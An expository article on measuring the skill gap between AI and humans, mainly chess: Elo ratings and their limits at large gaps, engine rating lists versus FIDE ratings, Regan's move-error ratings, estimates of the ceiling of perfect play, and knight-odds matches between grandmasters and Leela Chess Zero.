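# How far AI is ahead of humans in chess, Go, protein structure prediction and mathematics

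## How a gap in skill is measured

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human, and AI systems now match or beat the best people at predicting the shapes of proteins and at solving many kinds of mathematical problem. Their lead might resemble that of an expert over a novice, who plays the same game badly and could improve with practice. Or it might be closer to the lead of a human over an animal, a comparison often made in arguments about the risks of AI. Estimates of the lead depend on how one measures skill, and different fields allow different measures.

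| Kind of measure | What it records | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Who beats whom, and how often | Chess, Go |
| Handicap | The head start that makes a contest even | Chess, Go |
| Absolute error | The distance from a known right answer | Protein structures; moves in chess and Go, with a strong program as judge |
| Solve rate | The share of a fixed set of problems that a person or system answers correctly | Mathematics |

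### Elo ratings

Many chess games end in a draw. A win earns 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A player's *expected score* against a given opponent is their average number of points per game.

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, built a rating system on this quantity around 1960. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. If D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, the version of the formula in common use is:

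expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating lead (D) | Expected score | Ratio of points, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio in the last column by ten. After each game, a player's rating is corrected by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score. For a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) that multiple is normally 10, so a grandmaster who draws against someone rated 200 points lower loses 10 × (0.76 − 0.5), or 2.6 points.

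Elo (1978) explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that only differences between ratings have real significance, and that he took 2000 as the mark of a strong club player from tradition. On his scale, novices were rated below 1200. A typical grandmaster today is rated about 2500, and a handful of players reach 2800.

A rating difference is also only as reliable as the *rating pool* it comes from, meaning a group of players who play one another and whose ratings are therefore comparable. This matters for *engines*, the programs that play board games, because they mostly play other engines, but ratings can be distorted in an all-human pool too. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, examined five years of games under FIDE, the world chess federation, and found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. Against opponents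 rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like 1144 players and players rated near 2000 performed like 1731 players, so a published gap of 1,000 points was really less than 600. Sonas attributed most of this to young newcomers, who entered the pool with ratings that were too low and then took points from established opponents, who became underrated in turn. In March 2024 FIDE compensated by raising all ratings below 2000, so that a rating of 1000 became 1400 and a rating of 1500 became 1700. Gaps between beginners and masters measured in older FIDE ratings should be reduced accordingly.

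### Expected score and win rate

Where draws are common, the expected score can be well above the share of games won. A player who wins three games in four and loses the other has an expected score of 75%, as does a player who wins two and draws two. The formula puts both players 191 points ahead of their opponents, although most people would call the second record more dominant.

*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives actual result frequencies from 7.7 million tournament games played between January 2016 and April 2023. When White was rated around 2500 and Black around 2300, White won 69.3% of the games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%. White's score was therefore 78%, since a draw counts as half a point. Draws were more common among stronger players, rising from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400.

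Draws therefore limit how far one player's rating can be above another's. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, gives the example of a player rated 2800 who can draw one game in fifty against a stronger opponent. The opponent's rating cannot be above about 3600, even if the opponent wins the other forty-nine games. A draw counts as half a point, so one draw in fifty is a score of 1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points.

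### Why large gaps are hard to measure

Suppose that an engine plays 100 games against masters with an average rating of 2400, and scores 99 points. To turn the score into a rating, run the formula backwards:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. For p = 0.99, the lead is 798 points, which gives the engine a *performance rating* of 3198. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score equals their actual score.

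If the engine scores 98 points instead, its performance rating is 3076, and if it scores 99.5, the rating is 3320. That difference of three half-points in 100 games moves the estimate by more than 240 rating points, whereas around an even score it would move it by about 10. If the engine wins all 100 games, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. An engine with a true expected score of 99% that never draws has a 37% chance of doing this (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is 0.37). A perfect score shows that the gap is large and gives a rough lower bound on it, but no upper bound.

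The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. Elo assumed that a player's performances vary from game to game along the bell-shaped normal curve, while the formula above comes from the logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. For a score of 76%, the conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), which follows Elo's original approach, gives a lead of 202 points, and the formula gives 200. At 99%, the table gives 677 points and the formula 798, so the performance rating of the engine in the example would be about 120 points lower under FIDE's table. For a score of 100%, FIDE lists 800 points but notes that the true figure is "necessarily indeterminate".

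There is little data on which curve fits better at long range, because very strong players seldom meet very weak ones. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports that Sonas found only 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000 from January 2022 to April 2023. The favourites scored 96.5%, whereas FIDE's table predicts 98% to 100% for such gaps. Some of the shortfall probably arises because, as Sonas had found, the weaker half of the pool was underrated. FIDE's rules have also reduced the evidence. For years FIDE treated any gap above 400 points as a gap of 400 when it updated ratings, a rule it dropped in October 2025 for players rated 2650 and above. Since December 2024, some fast games between players 600 or more points apart have not counted for ratings, according to FIDE's *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024).

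There is also experimental evidence that the Elo model does not hold exactly over large gaps in skill. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of measuring the gap between the weakest and strongest programs in a set of graded strength. One adds up the gaps between neighbours, and the other matches the strongest program directly against the weakest. Both would give the same number if the Elo model held exactly, but in the experiments the numbers differed. A gap of 800 points or more is therefore partly an extrapolation, and it helps to know whether it came from direct games or from a chain of smaller steps.

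### Odds, handicap stones and komi

Handicaps avoid much of this problem. If the stronger side gives up enough at the start, the score moves back towards even, where every game is informative. The *break-even handicap* is the one at which two unequal players each score 50%.

The usual handicap in chess is *material odds*, where the stronger side starts without a piece such as a knight, rook or queen. Players conventionally value a knight at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Material odds were common in the nineteenth century, when most serious chess consisted of matches between two individuals and uneven matches were dull without a handicap.

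Elo warned that theory offers no way to convert the handicap of a knight into rating points. He said that measuring it would take matches between equal players, first on level terms and then with one player, then the other, giving the handicap, followed by matches between unequal players with and without it. He wanted at least 30 games in every match. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, the slope of the curve that links an advantage on the board to an expected score changes with the players' rating level, so the same knight is worth a different number of rating points to beginners and to masters.

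Go has a more regular handicap. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation called *komi*, which is 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents tied scores, so draws are very rare and the expected score is almost the same as the win rate.

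When two Go players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with *handicap stones* on the board. Each stone is worth roughly one free move. Amateur ranks rise from the "kyu" grades for learners to the "dan" grades for strong players, and a difference of one rank corresponds to about one stone.

However, the gap in skill that a handicap stone represents depends on how strong the players are. Cauwet and colleagues reproduce figures from a European database of rated players in which weak players needed a lead of 400 points, or about four ranks, to win 75% of their games, while strong amateurs needed only 100 points, or one rank. They also note that fair komi, the points given to White for moving second, grows as players get stronger. Similarly, in chess, Milvang puts the value of White's first move at 19 rating points when the players average 1800 and at 36 when they average 2400.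 Because stronger players gain more from the same head start, handicaps between amateurs should not be used to interpret a handicap between a champion and an engine.

### Why rating points do not convert between games

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76% in any game that fits the Elo model. But 1,000 points in Go and 1,000 points in chess represent different gaps in skill, because the structure of a game determines how much a given edge in skill affects the results.

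In a game without draws, a player who is 200 rating points ahead has a 76% chance of winning. If each "game" is instead a best-of-three match, that chance rises to 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 308 points. The measured gap grows by about half, even though neither player's skill has changed.

Cauwet and colleagues observed the effect in Chinese Dark Chess, a game with face-down pieces, when they doubled the size of the board and the number of pieces. The gap between the strongest and weakest programs in the same set was 271 points on the ordinary board and 324 on the larger one.

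Chance narrows the gaps between players' ratings. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) describes a proposal by the economists Öchsler, Dürsch and Lambrecht to use the spread of ratings in a game to test how far skill decides it. Poker has a narrow spread, so by this test it is mainly a game of chance. In *Ludometrics*, Gilbert and Wells (2018) define luck as whatever is not explained by the variation in effective skill within a population. By that definition, even chess and Go contain some luck, and the amount depends on who is playing. Rating gaps are therefore best compared with other gaps in the same game, such as an engine's lead over the champion with the champion's lead over a club player.

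### Errors and solve rates

Unlike relative measures and handicaps, which need an opponent, absolute error is measured against a correct answer. In protein structure prediction, laboratory experiments provide that answer, and the error is a distance between the atoms' predicted and measured positions. An error of zero means the prediction matches the experiment exactly, although the experiment has errors of its own.

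The best move in most chess positions isn't known for certain, so researchers rely on a strong engine's evaluations. The *move error* is how much worse the engine rates the played move than the best move. Regan and colleagues used the engine Rybka 3 to examine games from 2006 to 2009, measuring errors in pawns and scaling them down in positions where one side was far ahead. Their model's expected error per move was 0.088 for players rated 2200 and 0.057 for players rated 2700. Because the method needs only the moves, it can compare people who never met. For instance, it indicated that the players rated above 2700 at the time of the study played at least as accurately as Anatoly Karpov, the world champion of the late 1970s, did in his prime, when the top rating was just under 2700.

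Move errors can also be used to check ratings. Lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) plot how often players chose the engine's top-ranked move. After FIDE's rating correction of March 2024, that share rose in a nearly straight line with rating, as would be expected if the scale were sound. The relationship between rating and average error size was still curved below 1800.

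A low average error may reflect an easy game, since quiet positions produce small errors whoever is playing. The engine measuring the errors also has to be clearly better than the player. An engine can grade a grandmaster's moves, but it will tend to miss the mistakes of an equally strong engine, since it would often have made them too.

The basic measure in mathematics is the solve rate, the share of problems solved. It depends on the difficulty of the problems, so a score of 90% on school problems is not comparable to 90% on research problems. If a system solves every problem in a set, the set cannot measure how much harder a problem it could solve. A comparison with people also requires that people attempt the same problems under similar limits on time and tools. The human solve rate on open problems is zero by definition, so an AI solution shows that the system did something no person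 had yet done, but the two solve rates cannot be expressed as a ratio.

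## Chess on even terms: the rating gap and the ceiling of perfect play

The strongest chess engine is Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain. CCRL, a group of hobbyists who test engines by playing them against one another, rated it 3650 in November 2026. The top-rated human in December 2026 was Magnus Carlsen of Norway, world champion from 2013 to 2023. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives his rating that month as 2804, his lowest since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura only 12 points behind. Carlsen holds the record for the highest human rating, 2882, which he first reached in 2014.

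### What the ratings predict

An engine's rating depends on its hardware and thinking time. CCRL's rules give each engine the equivalent of 15 minutes for every 40 moves on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013, and testers with faster machines shorten the time to match. The engines may not calculate during the opponent's turn or learn from earlier games, and they start from general-purpose opening books of at most 12 moves. CEGT, a second group of testers, uses games of 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported a rating of 3612, plus or minus 11 points, for Stockfish 18 on a single processor after 2,800 games.

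| Stockfish's rating | List and conditions | Lead over Carlsen in December 2026 (2804) | Lead over the human record (2882) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3650 | CCRL, November 2026, 40 moves in 15 minutes | 846 | 768 |
| 3612 | CEGT, February 2026, 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move | 808 | 730 |

By the Elo formula, a lead of 846 points gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 99.2%. Carlsen would score about three quarters of a point per 100 games, which could mean three draws and 197 losses in 200 games. At his peak rating, he would score 1.2 points per 100 games.

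The comparison favors Carlsen in one way. His rating comes mostly from slow games, in which each player has at least an hour and often several, while Stockfish's rating comes from much faster games on an old processor. Stockfish would be stronger than the listed version if it ran on a modern computer with as much time as Carlsen gets.

### The last games without a handicap

Nobody has checked this prediction in games, because top players stopped playing serious matches on even terms against the best engines about twenty years ago. In June 2005 Hydra, a program that ran on special-purpose hardware, played six games in London against Michael Adams, who was then in the world's top ten. Adams drew one game and lost five. The last reigning world champion to play an even match against an engine was Vladimir Kramnik, who played six games against Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006. He drew four and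 lost two, one after he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

Deep Fritz scored 4 out of 6 against an opponent rated 2750, which gives a performance rating of about 2870. Hydra scored 5.5 out of 6, which gives about 3150. Six games are far too few to estimate either rating precisely, especially Hydra's. Humans could still win occasionally at the time. Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in a game in Bilbao in November 2005, which seems to be the last human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions.

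In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 against weaker human opponents at a tournament in Buenos Aires, for a performance rating of 2898. Since then, top grandmasters who have faced leading engines in publicised matches have usually been given a handicap or computer help, as Nakamura was against Stockfish in 2014. The direct evidence therefore puts the engines of 2005 to 2009 between slightly and clearly above the best humans. All evidence of greater strength comes from games between engines.

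### Why the subtraction is doubtful

Engines and humans are rated in separate pools, so subtracting 2804 from 3650 is valid only if both ratings are on the same scale. The Swedish testing group SSDF calibrated its engine ratings using games against people in 2000, and the engine lists have no more recent calibration of that kind. An engine first passed 2900 on the SSDF list in 2006, and by September 2008 the top engine was rated 3238. These and all later increases came from engines beating older engines.

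The overall level of the ratings on a list depends partly on how its testers set it up. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes several lists, among them one for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and one for Chess324, which shuffles fewer of them. Stockfish 18 had 4093 points on the Chess960 list and 3829 on the Chess324 list. Dragon 3.3, a weaker engine, had 3998 and 3734. Both engines were rated 264 points higher on the Chess960 list, but the gap between them was 95 points on both lists. The gap between two engines can therefore stay about the same from one list to another, even though a single rating means very little on its own.

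The rating gaps between engines may also be too wide to apply to the human scale. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped design the engines Rybka 3 and Komodo, argues that rating differences from engine-against-engine games overstate the differences that would appear against people. One plausible reason is that engines resemble one another. Two versions of a program search the same kinds of move and judge positions in similar ways, so the version that searches slightly deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more, and it has the same advantage game after game. Humans go wrong for other reasons, so the extra depth that decides a game between two engines may make no difference against a person who would have lost to either.

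If engine ratings matched the human scale at 2900, the level the top engine reached on the Swedish list in 2006, then Stockfish's remaining 750 points come from games between engines. The table shows what happens if only some of those points carry over to games against people.

| Share of the 750 points that carries over | Stockfish's rating on the human scale | Lead over Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points in 100 games |
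|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3650 | 846 | 0.8 |
| Three quarters | 3463 | 659 | 2.2 |
| Half | 3275 | 471 | 6.2 |

These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual share. Even with the lowest one, Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is larger than Carlsen's lead over an ordinary grandmaster.

The lists' large rating gaps are also open to doubt because they are measured indirectly. CCRL instructs testers to avoid pairing engines about 400 points or more apart, so the gap between a current engine and one from 2006 is the sum of many smaller gaps. Cauwet and colleagues found that such sums do not match the results of direct games.

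Draws may distort the gaps in the opposite direction, making them look too small. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 fast games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, scoring 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. When 62% of games are drawn, a real improvement in play can raise a rating only slightly. Engines that defend well enough to draw with Stockfish hide part of its superiority, which would show more clearly against a human who cannot defend that well. This effect is strongest among the best engines, while Kaufman's objection applies to the whole rise in ratings since 2006. The true lead under CCRL's conditions is probably below 850 points, but no available data show how far below.

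A ten-game match would give useful evidence about which end of the table is closer to the truth, though it could not settle the exact figure. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one participant suggested that a player rated about 2800 take on a top engine with "draw odds", which means that a draw counts as a win for the human. The participant thought at least ten games would be necessary, and that arranging them might be the problem. If the human never wins outright, the chance of at least one draw in ten games is about 14% if the engine's lead is 846 points and about 74% if it is 471 points.

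### Rating players by their moves

Move errors can be used to compare people and programs despite their separate rating pools, because one engine can evaluate the moves of both. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) worked out how to relate move errors to ratings. They grouped games by the players' ratings, from 1600 to 2700, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position to a nominal depth of 13 half-moves. They left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

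The next step was to scale the errors. In more than 150,000 games, players made larger errors when one side was already ahead, and the pattern fitted a rule that converts an evaluation of x pawns to ln(1 + x). Slipping from a level position to a pawn down counts as ln 2, or 0.69, while slipping from three pawns ahead to two counts as ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29. A five-pawn blunder also counts for less than twice as much as a two-pawn blunder, which is sensible because either usually loses the game.

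Regan and Haworth then modelled how a player chooses among the available moves. Let δ be the scaled amount by which a move falls short of the best one, p₀ the probability that the player finds the best move, and p the probability of the inferior move. The model is:

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

p = p₀^(1/y)

The probabilities of all the moves in a position must add up to 1. The number s stands for *sensitivity*, and a small s means the player notices small differences between moves. The number c stands for *consistency*, and a large c means the player seldom chooses poor moves.

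The best fit was about s = 0.078 and c = 0.50 for players rated around 2700, and about s = 0.165 and c = 0.43 for players rated around 1600. Suppose a position has only two legal moves. If the second move is worse by a scaled 0.2, then under the model the stronger player chooses it 25% of the time and the weaker player 32%. If it is worse by 1.0, the figures are 7% and 18%. In this example, the stronger player's advantage is greatest in avoiding serious mistakes, and both players often miss small differences.

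In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) used the model to calculate an *intrinsic performance rating* (IPR). He fitted s and c to a player's games, then calculated the average error that someone with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from the world championship events of 2005 to 2007. Using the same positions for everybody is meant to remove the advantage of having played easy games. The table gives the average errors for the games of 2006 to 2009, in scaled pawns per move.

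| Players' rating | Average error in their own games | Expected error on the fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 | 0.0572 |
| 2600 | 0.064 | 0.0624 |
| 2500 | 0.071 | 0.0689 |
| 2400 | 0.074 | 0.0749 |
| 2300 | 0.088 | 0.0843 |
| 2200 | 0.092 | 0.0883 |
| 2000 | 0.115 | |
| 1800 | 0.122 | |
| 1600 | 0.137 | |

A straight line through the six values in the last column gives the formula for the rating:

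IPR = 3571 − 15413 × error

According to this line, 100 rating points correspond to a difference of only 0.0065 pawns per move. Players rated near 1600 made errors about two and a half times as large as those of players rated near 2700, and they chose Rybka's top move 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the stronger players.

The line is reasonably accurate below the range that Regan used to draw it, giving 1909 for the group around 2000 and 1561 for the group around 1600. It is also accurate for large collections of elite games. For 51,962 moves from the strongest tournaments up to January 2012, the IPR was 2742 and the players' average rating was 2760.

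IPR estimates from small samples are less reliable. In games 10 to 29 of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, nineteen of them draws, the IPR was 3002, almost 300 points above the players' ratings. For the whole match it was 2810. The higher figure more likely came from cautious play, which produced positions that were easy to handle, than from a temporary gain in skill. The fixed set of positions probably did not fully correct for this effect.

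Ratings based on moves also exist for current players. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) for 8 November put Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan first with 2898, based on 110 games, when his Elo rating was 2778. Everyone in the top ten had a higher rating from moves than from results, by between 49 points for Caruana and 221 points for Denis Lazavik of Belarus. A rating on one scale therefore cannot be subtracted directly from a rating on the other, and the engine lists present the same difficulty.

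### What the intercept means

With an error of zero, Regan's formula gives a rating of 3571. Regan concluded from this that perfect play would rate below 3600, at least "from the vantage" of Rybka 3 at that search depth. This qualification matters because Rybka's evaluations were not very accurate in such a shallow search. Kaufman estimated that its rating would be about 2750 at depth 14, and Regan and Haworth used this to estimate a rating of 2650 to 2700 at depth 13.

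A player who copied Rybka's first choice on every move would have an average error of zero and an IPR of 3571, yet would play exactly as well as Rybka at depth 13, which is worse than Carlsen. A player who never made a real mistake would get a lower IPR, because whenever Rybka misevaluated a position, the correct move would count as an error. The 3571 figure is therefore the rating at which human players would stop disagreeing with Rybka if they kept improving along the same straight line, which has to be extended almost 900 points beyond the strongest group in the data.

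A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan repeated the exercise with newer games and several versions of the method.

| Data and method | Rating at "perfection" |
|---|---|
| Average error, 2006–2009 games, straight line | 3571 |
| Average error, July–December 2024 games, straight line | 3193 |
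| Average error, January 2025 games, curved line | about 3500 |
| Average error, online blitz games, Chess.com ratings | over 4600 |
| Agreement with the engine's first choice, at 100% | above 5000 |

Dozens of engines are now rated above the estimate of 3193. The online estimate is high partly because blitz games contain more errors and partly because Chess.com's ratings are at least 200 points higher than FIDE's. After adjusting for both, Regan thought it might correspond to about 3800. Major engines choose the same best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths he used, so complete agreement with an engine is also the wrong target. The rating that corresponds to 75% agreement is between 3500 and 4000, a range he considered reasonable on other grounds.

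Regan attributed the scatter in the estimates to the limits of the engine analysis behind his newer data. That analysis has a strength of about 3100 to 3200, so the data can distinguish levels of play up to about 3100, and beyond that they are mostly noise. He warned that any higher estimate needs other evidence. Move errors can therefore confirm that the engines are well above Carlsen, by perhaps 300 points or more, but not that they lead him by 850.

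### An argument for a ceiling

*Perfect play* means never turning a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Databases hold exact results for positions with seven pieces or fewer, but nobody can look up the right moves from the start of a game. Regan's argument for a limit on ratings doesn't require knowing those moves.

Regan calls a way of playing "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half the games and losing the rest. Under the Elo formula, a 25% score corresponds to a rating deficit of 400 × log10(3), or 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. No opponent can therefore be rated more than 191 points above a top-class engine. Regan thought it plausible that the best engines already met this standard on ordinary computers, with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. If Stockfish 17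 did, no player could have a rating higher than the 3800s. He considered 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

The conversion into rating points is arithmetic, so the argument depends on the claim that Stockfish would score 25% against a perfect opponent. Nobody can test that directly, but later engines give some indication. Stockfish's developers found that version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. If the gains add up, version 17 is 90 points behind version 19 and should score about 37% against it. That is well above 25%, but 90 points is already almost half of the improvement that Regan's argument allows.

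The real gain is probably smaller. Engine developers usually start their test games from openings that favour one side, because balanced openings lead to so many draws that improvements are hard to detect. Rating gaps measured this way tend to be wider than those measured from the normal starting position. Still, future engines could refute Regan's claim about Stockfish 17. If one of them scored clearly more than 75% against version 17 under the conditions he described, version 17 would not be top-class and the estimated ceiling would have to rise.

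"Every possible opponent" includes opponents that know the engine's weaknesses. If an engine always played the same move in the same position, an opponent that had found a winning line could repeat it, so Regan assumed that the engine varies its moves slightly. Even then, the opponent that scores best against Stockfish may not be an ordinary perfect player. A perfect player in a drawn position often has several moves that keep the draw, and if it picked among them at random, Stockfish might draw easily. A perfect player that always picked the move most likely to make Stockfish err would score better and get a higher rating. Perfect play therefore has no single rating, even in principle. Regan's limit covers both kinds of player if his premise is right.

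The argument also assumes that chess is a draw with best play, which almost all experts believe but nobody has proved. If White could force a win from the start, a perfect opponent would win every game it played as White. Stockfish would then need to average at least half a point per game as White to reach 25% overall.

The 191 points are added to Stockfish's rating, so any error in that rating carries over to the ceiling. On CCRL's November 2026 list, a top-class Stockfish is rated 3650, which implies a ceiling of at most 3841. If only three quarters of the engines' rating gain since 2006 applies on the human scale, the same calculation gives a ceiling near 3650.

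### Other estimates of the ceiling

Stockfish's score against a perfect opponent is unknown, but its rating deficit can be calculated from the share of games it would draw. Regan, Macieja and Haworth made the same calculation for a human who draws one game in fifty. If Stockfish draws a share d of its games and loses the rest, its deficit is 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).

| Share of games Stockfish would draw | Perfect opponent's lead | Ceiling if Stockfish has 3650 |
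|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 3685 |
| 75% | 89 | 3739 |
| 50% | 191 | 3841 |
| 20% | 382 | 4032 |
| 2% | 798 | 4448 |

The right row depends on how often a nearly perfect defender makes a mistake, and games between existing engines are only a rough guide to that. In Schröder's games, the engine closest to Stockfish, a development version of Reckless, drew 69% of its 3,000 games, won 9% and lost 22%. A perfect opponent would presumably win more often than Stockfish does. But Schröder's games were fast, and engines make fewer errors with more time. The middle rows look the most plausible, but this is a judgement, since nobody has seen a perfect opponent play.

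Random play also gives a limit, though a very loose one. A player who picks legal moves at random will, once in an enormous number of games, choose correctly every time and draw with a perfect opponent. If a game lasts 50 moves and one legal move in three keeps the draw at each turn, the random player draws one game in 3^50, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of about 9,700 points. If only one move in 35 keeps the draw, the gap is about 31,000 points. Both figures are finite, so the scale must have a ceiling, but they are far too large to help in choosing between 3600 and 4400. They also apply the formula far beyond the range that any data support.

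A reasonable guess, based mostly on Regan's argument and the draw rates, is that the ceiling lies between about 3700 and 4000 on the engine lists. The estimates from move errors add little, because they start from data that stop being informative at 3100.

### How a low ceiling changes the meaning of the gap

An adult who knows noughts and crosses well never loses, so even a perfect player would have no rating lead over them. Chess is far harder, but if the ceiling of perfect play is low, the strongest players also begin to draw with better opponents, which limits how large a rating lead any opponent can have.

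If the ceiling is 3841, Carlsen at 2804 is 1,037 points below perfect play, and Stockfish's lead of 846 points over him covers about four fifths of that distance. By the formula, Carlsen would draw about three games in 200 against Stockfish and about one in 200 against a perfect player. It would take something like a thousand games to tell the two opponents apart reliably by their results against him. The perfect player might still be far ahead of Stockfish in other respects, such as speed or how much computing it needs.

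The size of the rating gap therefore depends on the game as well as the players. A lead of 850 points is large by human standards, but it may be close to the largest lead over the world's best player that chess allows from an even start. The gap doesn't show that engines are only modestly better at the underlying skill, or that a much more capable system would have a much larger lead. If the ceiling is instead near 4400, Stockfish has covered only about half the distance from Carlsen to perfect play, and ratings can still show further progress.

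The ceiling applies to games from the normal starting position, where a competent defender starts from a drawn position. When the stronger side starts without a knight or a rook, it would lose against perfect play, so the result depends on how many mistakes the weaker side makes.

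## Chess with pieces removed: what handicap makes the game even

People make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think, so the handicap that makes a game against an engine even depends on the time limit. In games that last several hours, a strong grandmaster is about even with an engine that starts without a knight. In games that last a few minutes, the best players in the world lose to an engine that starts without a rook.

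Chess players write a time control as minutes per player plus seconds added after each move, so 3+2 means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds after each move. Games at about this speed are *blitz*, and games with only a minute or two per player are *bullet*. Players have roughly 10 to 30 minutes each in *rapid* games and an hour or more in *classical* games.

### From Komodo to Leela

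In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, then one of the strongest engines, 5–1 when it gave him knight odds. A later version, Komodo Dragon, did better, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving them odds.

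Results began to change with Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, a free engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. In November 2023 its developers put LeelaKnightOdds on the chess site Lichess, where anyone could play it. They expected it to perform at a rating of around 2600 in games with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move (Lc0, 2023). The Czech grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3 in March 2024. To prepare, he played through more than 250 games by hand, worked out solid openings, and set himself rules such as exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*).

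Later that year the developers switched to a network trained specially for odds games. The American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman then played 18 unofficial games against it, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. He won 2, drew 2 and lost 14. In December 2024 another American grandmaster, Awonder Liang, lost a match 9.5 to 4.5.

Liang's match gives a rough measure of the program's improvement, because his rating was almost the same as Navara's. According to Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, and Liang 2 out of 10 at the same speed. By the Elo formula, Navara performed 191 points above the program and Liang 241 points below it, so the program gained about 430 points in nine months, though sixteen games are too few for a precise estimate. Faster hardware probably doesn't explain the gain, since the program was already running on four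 high-end graphics cards when it lost to Navara.

In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played Leela in the first exhibition match at knight odds, meaning Leela started without a knight, with a classical time control. He had 60 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved almost instantly. Benjamin won the eight-game match 4.5–3.5, with two wins, five draws and one loss. Kaufman, the grandmaster and engine designer who chooses the bots' networks and settings, reported the result in an exchange with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point in nine games against the same program, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

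### Why an ordinary engine gives odds badly

An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. This works well from a level position, but when the engine is a knight down, every line loses against best play, and it tends to choose the move that delays defeat the longest. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says that a deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". The search doesn't favor losing positions that a human opponent would find hard to win.

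During the Liang match, Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, asked why, in a lost position, a king move that allowed immediate checkmate was better than giving up a rook. Kaufman replied that the checkmate required a sacrifice that even a grandmaster might miss, whereas nobody at that level would fail to win with the extra rook. Both moves lose against perfect play, but the king move leaves perhaps a 1% chance of saving the game, while giving up the rook leaves almost none.

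Lc0's developers first tried to solve the problem with a setting called *contempt* (Lc0, July 2023). It adjusts the network's estimated probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the difference in strength between the players. For the first knight-odds bot, the developers set Leela's strength at 3300 and the opponent's at 2800. Leela then rates a tense position higher than a quiet one in which it is equally far behind, because the weaker player is more likely to make a mistake in the tense one.

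Contempt worked less well at larger odds, especially when Leela started without bishops. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks evaluated such positions as if the bishops were still on the board and did not account for the resulting pawn weaknesses. The developers therefore had the contempt version play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play, and used these games to adjust an existing Lc0 network. The new network could directly evaluate which positions give the side with fewer pieces good chances against a fallible opponent, and it needed less search to find reasonable moves.

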